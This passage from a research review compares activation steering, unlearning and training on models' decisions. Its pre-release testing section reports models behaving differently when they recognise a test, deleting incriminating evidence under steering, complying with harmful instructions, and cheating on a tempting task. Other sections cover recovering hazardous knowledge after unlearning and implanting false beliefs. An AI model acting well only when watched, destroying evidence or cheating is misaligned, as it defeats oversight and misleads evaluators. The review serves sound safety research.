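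The ranking also depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that, when fully tuned, beat every other activation method in all 12 of the paper's tests. Prompting remained best on *AxBench*, but the new method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. So the original finding still holds for simple steering vectors, and for most methods when the goal is to bring up a topic, but prompting is no longer always best.

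None of these scores shows that steering is harmless. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that *AxBench* checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. A steering vector could damage the model's factual knowledge or its refusal of dangerous requests without lowering the *AxBench* score.

### How long a change lasts

When Lai and colleagues retested people a day or more after brief exercises, the effects on their implicit scores had mostly disappeared. Steering can look similar because its direct effect ends when the software stops adding the vector, but nothing inside the model has faded. Steering never changed the weights, so the same input produces the original activations again.

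A closer human parallel is the sham intervention that taught people to fake the Implicit Association Test. It changed how they took the test without changing their associations. The parallel is imperfect because people have to remember and follow the instruction, whereas software applies a steering vector automatically. Steering can also have an indirect effect after it ends, because the text the model has already written stays in the conversation and influences what comes next.

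Training changes a model's weights, and unlike people's scores, which drifted back between sessions, the weights stay changed until someone alters them again. Further training, for example, brought bias back into debiased language models. But a lasting change in the weights doesn't guarantee a constant effect on decisions. Gemma's weights were the same before and after the chakra dialogue, yet its answers reversed.

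## Unlearning studies, where outputs and internal measures disagree

In many of the steering experiments, researchers changed an internal measure but the decision hardly improved. Unlearning often produces the opposite mismatch, where the model stops giving the unwanted answer but a probe can still read it from the activations.

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible outcomes of unlearning. *Deletion* removes the representations of a forgotten class from every layer of a network, while *suppression* leaves them in the middle layers and masks them at the output.

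Changing only the final layer is enough to suppress a class. Suppose an image classifier represents every airplane with the activations (1, 0), every ship with (−0.5, 0.87) and every bird with (−0.5, −0.87). The final layer has a set of weights for each class, equal to that class's activations. It scores each class by taking the dot product of those weights with the image's activations, then picks the highest score. An airplane scores 1 for "airplane" and −0.5 for the other two classes. If unlearning flips the airplane weights to (−1, 0), an airplane scores −1 for "airplane" and still −0.5 for the others, so the network misclassifies it. Ships and birds still score 1 for their own class and only 0.5 for "airplane", so the network classifies them correctly. Accuracy on airplanes drops from 100% to 0% even though the activations are unchanged.

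### Image classifiers that still separate a forgotten class

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, proved that one common method flips the weights this way in an idealized network whose activations stay fixed. They then tested real networks on three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 broad classes, such as airplanes and birds), CIFAR-100 (100 narrower classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

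The comparison covered six main unlearning methods. Random-label trains the network on the forgotten images with random labels. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. NegGrad+ trains the network to increase its error on the forgotten images and reduce it on the rest. SCRUB trains the network to give different outputs from the original network on the forgotten images. UNSIR damages the network with noise and then repairs it using the other classes. SVD removes the directions that the forgotten class occupies.

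To see what remained, Gao and colleagues froze each network and trained a probe on its last layer of activations, using labeled images of every class, including the forgotten one. The table shows the percentage of forgotten-class images that the network and the probe each classified correctly after a single class was removed.

| Model | CIFAR-10, network | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, network | CIFAR-100, probe |
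|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Random-label | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 3.8 | 73.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |

All six methods brought the network's own accuracy close to zero, but the probe still recognized most of the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, the probe did almost as well after random-label unlearning or SalUn as it did on the original network.

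Gao and colleagues also tried changing only the final layer, which leaves the activations before it unchanged. Retraining that layer on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 93%. Output accuracy therefore can't show whether information about a class has been deleted or only suppressed.

### Networks that never saw the data

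The last row of the table makes the probe results harder to interpret. The network in that row was trained from the start without the class, yet the probe recognized 77% of the class's images in CIFAR-10 and 85% in CIFAR-100. Features that a network learns for some classes also help distinguish new ones, and the probe learns the missing class's label from its own labeled examples.

The right baseline for a probe's accuracy is its accuracy on a retrained network, not zero. Only random-label, SalUn and UNSIR left more information about the CIFAR-10 class than retraining did, and no method did so for the CIFAR-100 class. On Tiny-ImageNet, all six methods did, with probe accuracies of 56% to 61% compared with 46% for the retrained network.

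The evidence for suppression is stronger when several classes are removed at once. All six methods then left probe accuracy higher than in the retrained network on every dataset, although some of the unlearned networks had not forgotten the classes in their outputs either. After SVD was applied to 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, for example, the network's accuracy on them fell only from 66% to 59%, and the probe's from 66% to 64%.

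Probe accuracy below the retrained network's isn't necessarily better. Gao and colleagues propose tying each class's final weights to its average activations, so that a network can't forget just by flipping weights. Combined with UNSIR, this cut the probe's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class to 31%. They count this as an advantage over retraining, and it may suit a developer who wants a network that is bad at recognizing the class. But a network that had never seen the class would separate it much better, so the low accuracy is a sign that the network has been through unlearning.

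Comparing an unlearned network with a single retrained one is unreliable, because networks trained on the same data from different random starts also differ from each other. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten networks without one CIFAR-10 class and scored how similarly each pair arranged the forgotten images, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gave a reference range of 0.78 to 0.84. An eleventh retrained network fell within that range, as expected. Networks from all seven unlearning methods fell below it, with average similarities to the retrained networks of 0.02 to 0.63.

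However, a network can differ from a retrained one without remembering the data. UNSIR had the lowest score, 0.02, but it had damaged the network so badly that accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 28%.

Yong and colleagues also measured how readily networks relearned the class when trained further on a few of its images. They counted a network as recovered once it recognized at least 90% of the class's test images.

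| Model | Probe accuracy on the class | Runs that recovered | Passes through the data needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 75% | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

The probe and the recovery test disagree about two of these methods. After Amnesiac, the probe detected the class easily, but the network never recovered it. After SCRUB, the probe did no better than on a retrained network, but the network recovered the class in only four or five passes. That recovery is misleading because accuracy on every other class was zero by then, as it would be if the network labeled every image an airplane. SSD and POUR-D provide the best evidence of remaining knowledge. After SSD and POUR-D, the probe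 detected the class more easily than in retrained networks, and the networks that recovered it did so sooner and kept most of their accuracy on other classes.

The probe's accuracy on retrained networks was 45% in this study and 77% in Gao and colleagues' study, although both used the same type of network and the same dataset. The difference could come from which class was forgotten, how the networks were trained, or which probe was used, so using another study's baseline can be misleading.

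The baseline matters just as much for a test that uses five labeled images to recover a class. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found that this test recognized 93% of forgotten CIFAR-10 images after SalUn, 41.5% in a retrained network and 25.5% in an untrained one. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 25.5%, 25.5% and 22.4%, so there was no sign that SalUn had left more information about the class than retraining had. The study also compared SalUn's choice of weights with a matched random control, and on CIFAR-10, changing a random half of the weights gave the same result to within a percentage point.

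Unlearning single records raises the same problem. A common output test predicts whether a record was in the training data, and 50% accuracy is no better than chance. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) ran this test on ten datasets of tabular records. For ten forgotten records in a German credit dataset, the test was right 64% to 72% of the time after unlearning. It was also right 70% of the time on networks retrained without those records, so the scores above 50% don't show that unlearning failed.

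For each forgotten record, Cosma and Finke then measured how closely the unlearned network's activations matched those of a retrained network, and subtracted the typical match for records that both networks had seen. They tested four methods, each with three sizes of forgotten set. All 12 differences were negative, meaning that the activations matched less closely on forgotten records, and 10 were statistically significant. Cosma and Finke interpret this as remaining memory.

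The gaps were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.005 on a scale where a perfect match is 1, and they depended on the definition of "typical". In a simpler significance test, all 12 gaps were significant when the baseline was the median match, but only 3 were when it was the mean, and 5 changed sign. A second measure, designed to work without a retrained network, should equal 0.50 after successful unlearning. It was higher on some datasets, but it was about as high in the retrained networks, so it probably reflected the data rather than memory.

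### Restoring a forgotten class or shortcut

Jang and colleagues tried to bring back a forgotten class without further training. They started with a vision transformer that had already learned from a large image collection, trained it on CIFAR-10, and applied 12 unlearning methods. A sparse autoencoder identified features specific to the forgotten class, birds. The researchers then replaced each of these features in the unlearned network:

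new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The remaining layers then produced an answer. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% in the model unlearned with random labels, and from 0% to between 63% and 96%, depending on the layer, in the model unlearned with SalUn. Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods only suppress the information they are meant to remove.

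The test makes restoration easy because the replacement values come from the original network, which recognized the birds. It also exaggerates the difference between the networks by a factor of 10, so a feature with a strength of 1 in the original network and 0.8 in the unlearned one is set to 2.8. A restored answer shows that the later layers can still act on bird features when given them, but not that the unlearned network had kept those features. The study also has no random control of the same strength.

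The retrained model could also be restored, from 0% to 99% at the last layer tested. Jang and colleagues point out that retraining started from the same pretrained transformer, which had probably already learned bird features. The inserted values could be another explanation. Either way, the test can't show that random-label unlearning leaves more behind than this kind of retraining.

One method, which resets some of the layers, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues call this deletion, but a network would also stay at 0% if its reset layers couldn't use the inserted features.

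*Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) raises a different objection to relying on probes. A new probe may read information that is of no use to the network's own final layer. The paper studies learned shortcuts instead of forgotten classes. In one dataset, most training photographs showed small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors, so a network could guess a dog's size from the setting.

Among dogs of the same size, a probe identified the setting with 95% accuracy, both in an ordinary network and on average after seven methods for reducing the shortcut. To find out whether the final layer could still use this information, Lu and Ji tripled the part of each image's activations that lay along the shortcut's direction. Accuracy in the worst-performing of the four combinations of size and setting fell by 21 to 46 percentage points in networks treated with four unlearning methods, by about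 11 with three other methods, and by only 2 in a network retrained on balanced data. Tripling the part along random directions instead changed this accuracy by less than a point.

Lu and Ji then retrained only the final layer of one of the unlearned networks, using both ordinary and strengthened activations. The earlier layers stayed the same, so a probe could read the setting exactly as well as before. But strengthening the shortcut now lowered performance by only 4 points instead of 36. Whether the readable information was a serious weakness depended on the final layer, so a probe alone can't prove that unlearning failed.

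A small drop in worst-group accuracy doesn't prove success either. Lu and Ji treat a drop of more than 15 points as substantial. On a dataset of land and water birds, retraining the final layer lowered worst-group accuracy by only 9 points but raised shortcut errors by 38 points, about as much as the unlearning methods did.

### Language models

Some unlearning methods for language models target the activations directly. Li and colleagues introduced one of the best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), in 2024. It pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction at one layer while trying to preserve the model's performance on everything else. After RMU, linear probes did poorly on questions about hazardous knowledge.

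Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that linear probes are too weak a test of unlearning. At each depth of the model, they trained a new output layer that could write whole answers, then tested it on questions outside its training set. After RMU, these layers recovered hazardous knowledge that linear probes had missed. The layers also recovered answers after unlearning methods that train only the model's outputs. Asked about the year of a party in a news story, one unlearned model answered 2004, but the new output layer at an earlier depth gave the correct answer, 2005.

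They also proved that a model's output can hide information completely. A language model computes its logits as Wh + b. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5, because only the differences matter. If moving h along some direction adds the same amount to every logit, anything stored along that direction has no effect on the model's next-word probabilities, but a probe can easily read it. The proof shows that such hiding is possible but doesn't show that unlearning methods work this way. The main experiments also lack a comparison model that never saw the material, so some of what the new output layers recovered may not have come from memory.

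Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains the model against the probes. The table shows scores before and after further training on a small part of the forgotten material. For TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the score is the percentage of the model's answers that imply the correct answer. For MUSE, the score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the model reproduces news articles.

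| Method | TOFU, before | TOFU, after | MUSE, before | MUSE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | – | 56.3 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 31.9 | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | – | – |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Training against the probes helped on MUSE, where PARS regained much less than NPO. On TOFU, the two methods ended with the same score.

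Some of the increase after further training is new learning. Models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO finished well above the original model on MUSE, so they can't only have recovered what it knew. To separate recovery from new learning, a study has to give the same training to a model that never saw the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison for Llama 2 on TOFU. The model that never saw the material learned the answers more slowly than the unlearned models did, and models from common methods such as NPO regained them quickly. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes rapid recovery as a consistent finding.

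Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the internal measures on language models for which the correct result was known. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of invented people and then tried to remove 48 of these facts. One comparison model never learned those 48 facts. To create known cases of suppression, Kaleem applied unlearning to other comparison models but froze their lower layers, so the facts had to remain there.

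Accuracy did not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught one, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. Internal measures did distinguish them, so Kaleem used those measures to judge two real methods. NPO (negative preference optimization) makes the old answers less likely than they were in the original model, and RMU scrambles activations. The figures below are AUROCs against the never-taught model, mostly for Qwen3-0.6B.

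| Measure | Suppressed by design | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from further training | 0.65–0.80 (both models) | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe found no more of the facts in the RMU model than in a model that had never learned them, but the RMU model relearned them much more easily than that model could learn them. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to the values that encoded the facts even after the activations lose any linear trace of them.

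Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. The figures for the last-layer probe and for relearning are almost the same, and with 48 people, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.06. The conflict appears mainly on a second scale, where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the original. On that scale, NPO scored at most 0.11 on a middle-layer probe and at least 0.70 on relearning. Kaleem warns that the relearning scale is unstable, and ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model.

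The probability assigned to the right answer distinguished every unlearned model from a model that was never taught the fact. A model that never learned someone's birthplace should not find the true city especially unlikely. But RMU made the right answer over 2,000 times less likely than it was in the never-taught model, and NPO reduced its probability far more. Part of NPO's effect was general damage, since it also lowered the probability of the right city for people no model had learned about. Counting correct answers doesn't reveal these differences, because both unlearned and never-taught models usually answer wrongly.

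In one attempt on GPT-2, RMU also changed the model's activations without causing any forgetting. The change was mainly at the first token of the prompt. The model became worse at predicting ordinary text but still correctly answered every question about the people it was supposed to forget.

How far activations move is therefore poor evidence of forgetting. One rule Kaleem tested required activations for the targeted facts to move at least 1.5 times as far as activations for facts about other people. LEACE failed this test on GPT-2, although it had removed all linear information about the cities. A Qwen3 model passed with the facts still present in its frozen layers.

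*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations in the first two-thirds of the layers stayed nearly the same after unlearning, as expected if unlearning suppresses knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 12 methods on four language models and found that methods that produced similar forgetting in the outputs could change the model's internals very differently.

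### Four combinations of change

The table shows what a researcher can conclude when the output, an internal measure, or both differ from those of the original model.

| Output | Internal measure | Example | What one can say about forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Barely changed | Random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class | The model no longer gives the answer. If the measure is clearly higher than in retrained models, suppression is likely. If retrained models give the same reading, it is no evidence that knowledge remains. |
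| Changed | Changed | RMU on Qwen3-0.6B, measured with a linear probe | The model no longer gives the answer, and this measure no longer detects it. Deletion is possible, but another measure or further training may still reveal the knowledge. |
| Barely changed | Changed | RMU on GPT-2 | The model has not forgotten, however far its activations have moved. |
| Barely changed | Barely changed | SVD on 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes | There is little sign of forgetting at either level. |

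## Interventions that did change decisions

Editing a model's activations can change its decisions substantially and in the intended direction. The clearest example comes from hiring.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real resumes from IT workers and asked which candidates to interview. They varied the names and pronouns so that each resume appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

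With short prompts, these instructions seemed to work. In the four open models, the average gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was 2 percentage points or less. When the researchers added a description of Meta's company culture, the gap grew to as much as 11.6 points, in favor of Black candidates. The models also favored women over men, by smaller margins. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

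Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. This gave one direction for race and another for gender. For a single direction u, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Every activation ends up at b along that direction, whatever it was before.

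Suppose two versions of a resume lie at 4 and 2 along u, and b is 3. Ordinary steering with a push of 1 would move them to 5 and 3, still 2 apart. The edit moves both to 3. Erasure would move both to 0, which also makes them equal but may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, erasure left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers applied the edit at every layer and token. They computed the directions from invented decision scenarios rather than the resumes, so the test also shows whether the directions carry over to new material. The table gives the percentage of candidates selected for interview with the Meta description, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

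| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 | −0.1 |

The edit nearly eliminated the average racial gap in all four models, but these averages slightly overstate the improvement because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With one of the instructions, Mistral went from favoring Black candidates by 14.4 points to favoring White candidates by 3.2. Ignoring direction, Mistral's average gap still fell from 11.6 points to 1.9. The gender gap in Gemma-3 12B shrank much less by this measure. Its average fell from 2.6 points to 0.7, but its average size ignoring direction fell only to 2.3.

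The models also reached equal rates in different ways. Mistral selected about as many White candidates as before and far fewer Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B selected both groups at higher rates than it had selected either one before. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but removing a preference for one group doesn't explain why a model would select more candidates from both. With the short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, overall rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

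The study does not report a control that edits random directions. General damage to the models is still unlikely to explain the smaller gaps, because each comparison uses the same resume and the models kept most of their knowledge. A random control would be more useful for explaining the jump in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, which might come from editing every layer and have nothing to do with race or gender.

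A further experiment replaced the candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network. Black candidates became alumni of Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, and White candidates became alumni of Georgetown or Emory. Two models favored the Howard and Morehouse alumni by about 7.6 points. After the edit, the average gap was at most 2.2 points in any model. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but the directions used in the edit came from scenarios about race and gender, so the smaller gap suggests that the models had been using the colleges as a sign of race.

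All the edited runs still included the written instructions against discrimination, so the study shows only how much editing adds to prompting.

### Directions for character traits

The hiring edit holds a property at a neutral value, but developers may instead want more or less of a trait. Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically extracts the associated activations. The vector is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it, and developers can steer towards the trait or away from it. The textbook suggests that steering away from a trait could counteract unwanted changes in character after further training, and that developers can use the same vectors to monitor a model. Later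 work built ten vectors, one for each end of the five main personality dimensions used in psychology, and combined them by adding and subtracting.

### Tests on models before release

Developers also use steering to find out why a model behaves well. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of its replies it wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behavior might have depended on recognizing the test.

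The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from each vector at every token.

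All 14 interventions reduced how often the model mentioned testing. With the most effective vectors, misaligned actions, such as deleting the evidence, rose from 0% to 8–9%. With most of the others, the rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered with the same strength along ten random autoencoder features. This had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned testing and produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 trials, so the 8 or 9 in 100 seen with the most effective vectors are unlikely to be due to chance.

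The control matches only the ten chosen features. The four vectors from pairs of texts had their own lengths, so stronger steering could explain some of their effects. The researchers also adjusted the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the replies. In one published example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

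The results also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero, but the model had mentioned testing in only 10% of its replies before steering, so there may have been less awareness to remove. An earlier version of the model, saved during training, was more sensitive to the same steering.

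In a separate set of 50 simulated conversations, steering the model away from "fake or suspicious content" made several kinds of bad behavior more common, and the strongest effects were much larger than those from steering random features. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

These experiments show that the representations can affect decisions, but not how much they matter without steering. To find out, the researchers sampled ten replies from the earlier version of the model for each of the 100 scenarios. Among replies that didn't mention testing, four of the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. So a feature can affect decisions and still explain little of the ordinary variation in behavior.

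Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, steering against representations of testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Sonnet 4.5 similarly became more compliant without acquiring new aims.

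Reports on later models focus more on reading representations than on changing them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but saw "only modest behavioral effects". For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognized some destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored how closely any internal sign of test awareness was connected to the model's choices. The judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness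 changes behavior. The objection is sound, because a judge who finds a connection in a transcript doesn't know what the model would have done without the awareness.

Changing the prompt is a more direct test, though it can't show which representation is responsible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. Starting the prompt with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%, so results for one model in this family may not apply to the next.

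### Beliefs that survive a challenge

In the hiring and testing experiments, researchers changed activations while the model ran. Training can make more far-reaching changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- A persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written for each claim.
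- AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another.
- Further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Another language model judged whether Llama's answers fitted the false claim or the true one, leaving out ambiguous answers. Some tasks involved the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs in the cake example. Both the prompt and the synthetic documents usually made Llama apply the false claim in these tasks, though less reliably when the claim was absurd. AlphaEdit rarely did. Nearly every edit succeeded in the earlier experiments on GPT-J, but success there meant giving the new answer to a direct prompt, which a model can do without changing its related decisions.

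The researchers also trained a probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. After either prompting or training on documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, so by this measure the two methods worked about equally well.

Prompted models often gave up the false claim when challenged, while models trained on documents mostly defended it. Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking them to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. A prompted model may only have been following an instruction until a new one replaced it. The probe could not distinguish this from a belief that holds up in argument.

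More reasoning didn't undo the training either. Four ways of making Qwen3-32B think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had little effect on how often it endorsed six implanted claims. The most implausible claims held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text about it.

A stricter probe found differences that the first had missed. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true or false claims that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

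The probe's ability to distinguish implanted claims from others doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that. Activations can therefore still differ after the decisions have changed, and probe readings can match even when the change is shallow. The experiments also don't show that the altered truth representation caused the altered decisions, because training on the documents could have produced both separately.

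### A readable signal that did not move a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe on the model's first language layer predicted how much of a task remained, explaining 95% of the variance. But the prediction barely changed when the researchers changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there. The probe seemed to rely on what the scene looked like rather than on the instructed task.

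The researchers call a property *strongly decodable* if the probe also responds correctly to changes like this. A second probe, trained with altered instructions, did respond to them but explained only 33% of the variance under normal conditions.

They call a property *steerable* if moving the reading makes the model act as it would if the new reading were true. To test this, they used the first kind of probe and calculated the push as

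h′ = h + (δ/‖w‖²)w

where δ is the desired change in the reading, here a fifth of the task. This push changes the probe's own reading by exactly δ. However, separate probes on the later layers registered no change, and the robot's movements did not come to resemble those in a demonstration one fifth of the task later.

The test was demanding because the right movement at a later stage depends on where the arm and the objects are by then, and changing the progress reading doesn't move them. The push may also have been very small. The formula gives the shortest push that produces the desired reading. Its length is δ/‖w‖, so the larger the probe's weights, the smaller the push. If ‖w‖ were 10, the push would have a length of 0.02. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength, so the result doesn't establish that progress plays no part in the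 robot's decisions.

The signal was still useful for monitoring. The researchers set an alarm to trigger when the reading fell too far behind the task's normal schedule. The alarm separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.960 across disturbances such as blurred or partly blocked images. Two detectors trained on other kinds of disturbance scored 0.894 and 0.857.

### Comparing the successes and failures

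The hiring edit may have been easier to achieve than the failed medical corrections. To treat two candidates equally, a model only has to stop responding to a difference between them, without getting any better at judging resumes. To correct a wrong exam answer, it has to move towards the right option, which changes from question to question. A constant push would favor the same option every time, unless later layers changed its effect. None of these studies compared the two kinds of decision using the same model, layers and intervention strength, so this explanation is a conjecture.

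The Sonnet 4.5 experiment made decisions worse, and it may be easier to disrupt good behavior than to produce it. This conjecture, at least in its simplest form, has some evidence against it, because the random features disrupted nothing in the 100 scenarios.

Better evidence supports adapting an intervention to the input. In the tool-calling study, the gate prevented most of the unneeded calls while blocking almost none of the needed ones. The hiring edit also adapts, because it moves each activation a different distance to reach the same value. But adapting isn't enough by itself. Liu's small network also adapted to each activation, yet raised accuracy on medical questions only slightly.

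*AxBench* compared ways of choosing the steering direction, and differences between averages worked better than probe weights. The hiring study used differences between averages and the robot study used probe weights, which fits this pattern. But many of the failed medical interventions also used differences between averages, so the choice of direction alone can't explain which interventions succeeded. Nobody has reported whether a difference between averages would steer the robot.

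An intervention's effect clearly depends on the layer. Jayabahu could control a lying model's answers at layer 24 but hardly at all at layer 40. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, found a similar contrast in BERT, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy." To predict "is" rather than "are", a model has to detect that the verb lies outside the clause "the officers love". Every layer contained this information, but the middle layers were the only ones where changing it affected the verb as English grammar predicts.

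The strength of an intervention also matters, since only the stronger ones in the triage study raised the number of detections. The hiring study had the widest coverage, editing every layer and token. This may have kept later layers from recovering a candidate's race from unedited parts of the text, but Karvonen and Marks did not compare it with an edit at a single layer. Liu steered up to five layers at once without success, so wider coverage doesn't guarantee a better result.

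It is plausible but untested that steering works for single traits and fails for computations with many steps. Steering worked for race, refusal and the recognition of a test, and failed for medical reasoning and arithmetic puzzles. But it also failed for the robot's progress, which is a single number, and in the chakra dialogue its effect reversed on simple yes-or-no questions. Liu's experiments come closest to a direct comparison, with some success at steering refusal and none at steering medical reasoning, but they used different layers and strengths for the two. Slocum and colleagues did change decisions that took several steps of reasoning, but they retrained the model on thousands of documents rather than adding a vector.

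## What evidence an intervention should supply

When researchers use a probe's reading to judge whether an intervention has changed a model's decisions, they are using what doctors call a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. Doctors often need to judge a treatment before they can count the deaths it prevents, so they measure something like blood pressure or tumor size instead.

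### A surrogate that failed

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Doctors prescribed drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year because of that effect, according to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020).

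The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saves lives. Its investigators recruited 2,309 patients and tried up to three drugs on them. In 1,727 patients (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and only these patients went on to receive either a drug or a placebo at random. The investigators therefore knew that the surrogate responded to treatment in everyone they compared. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

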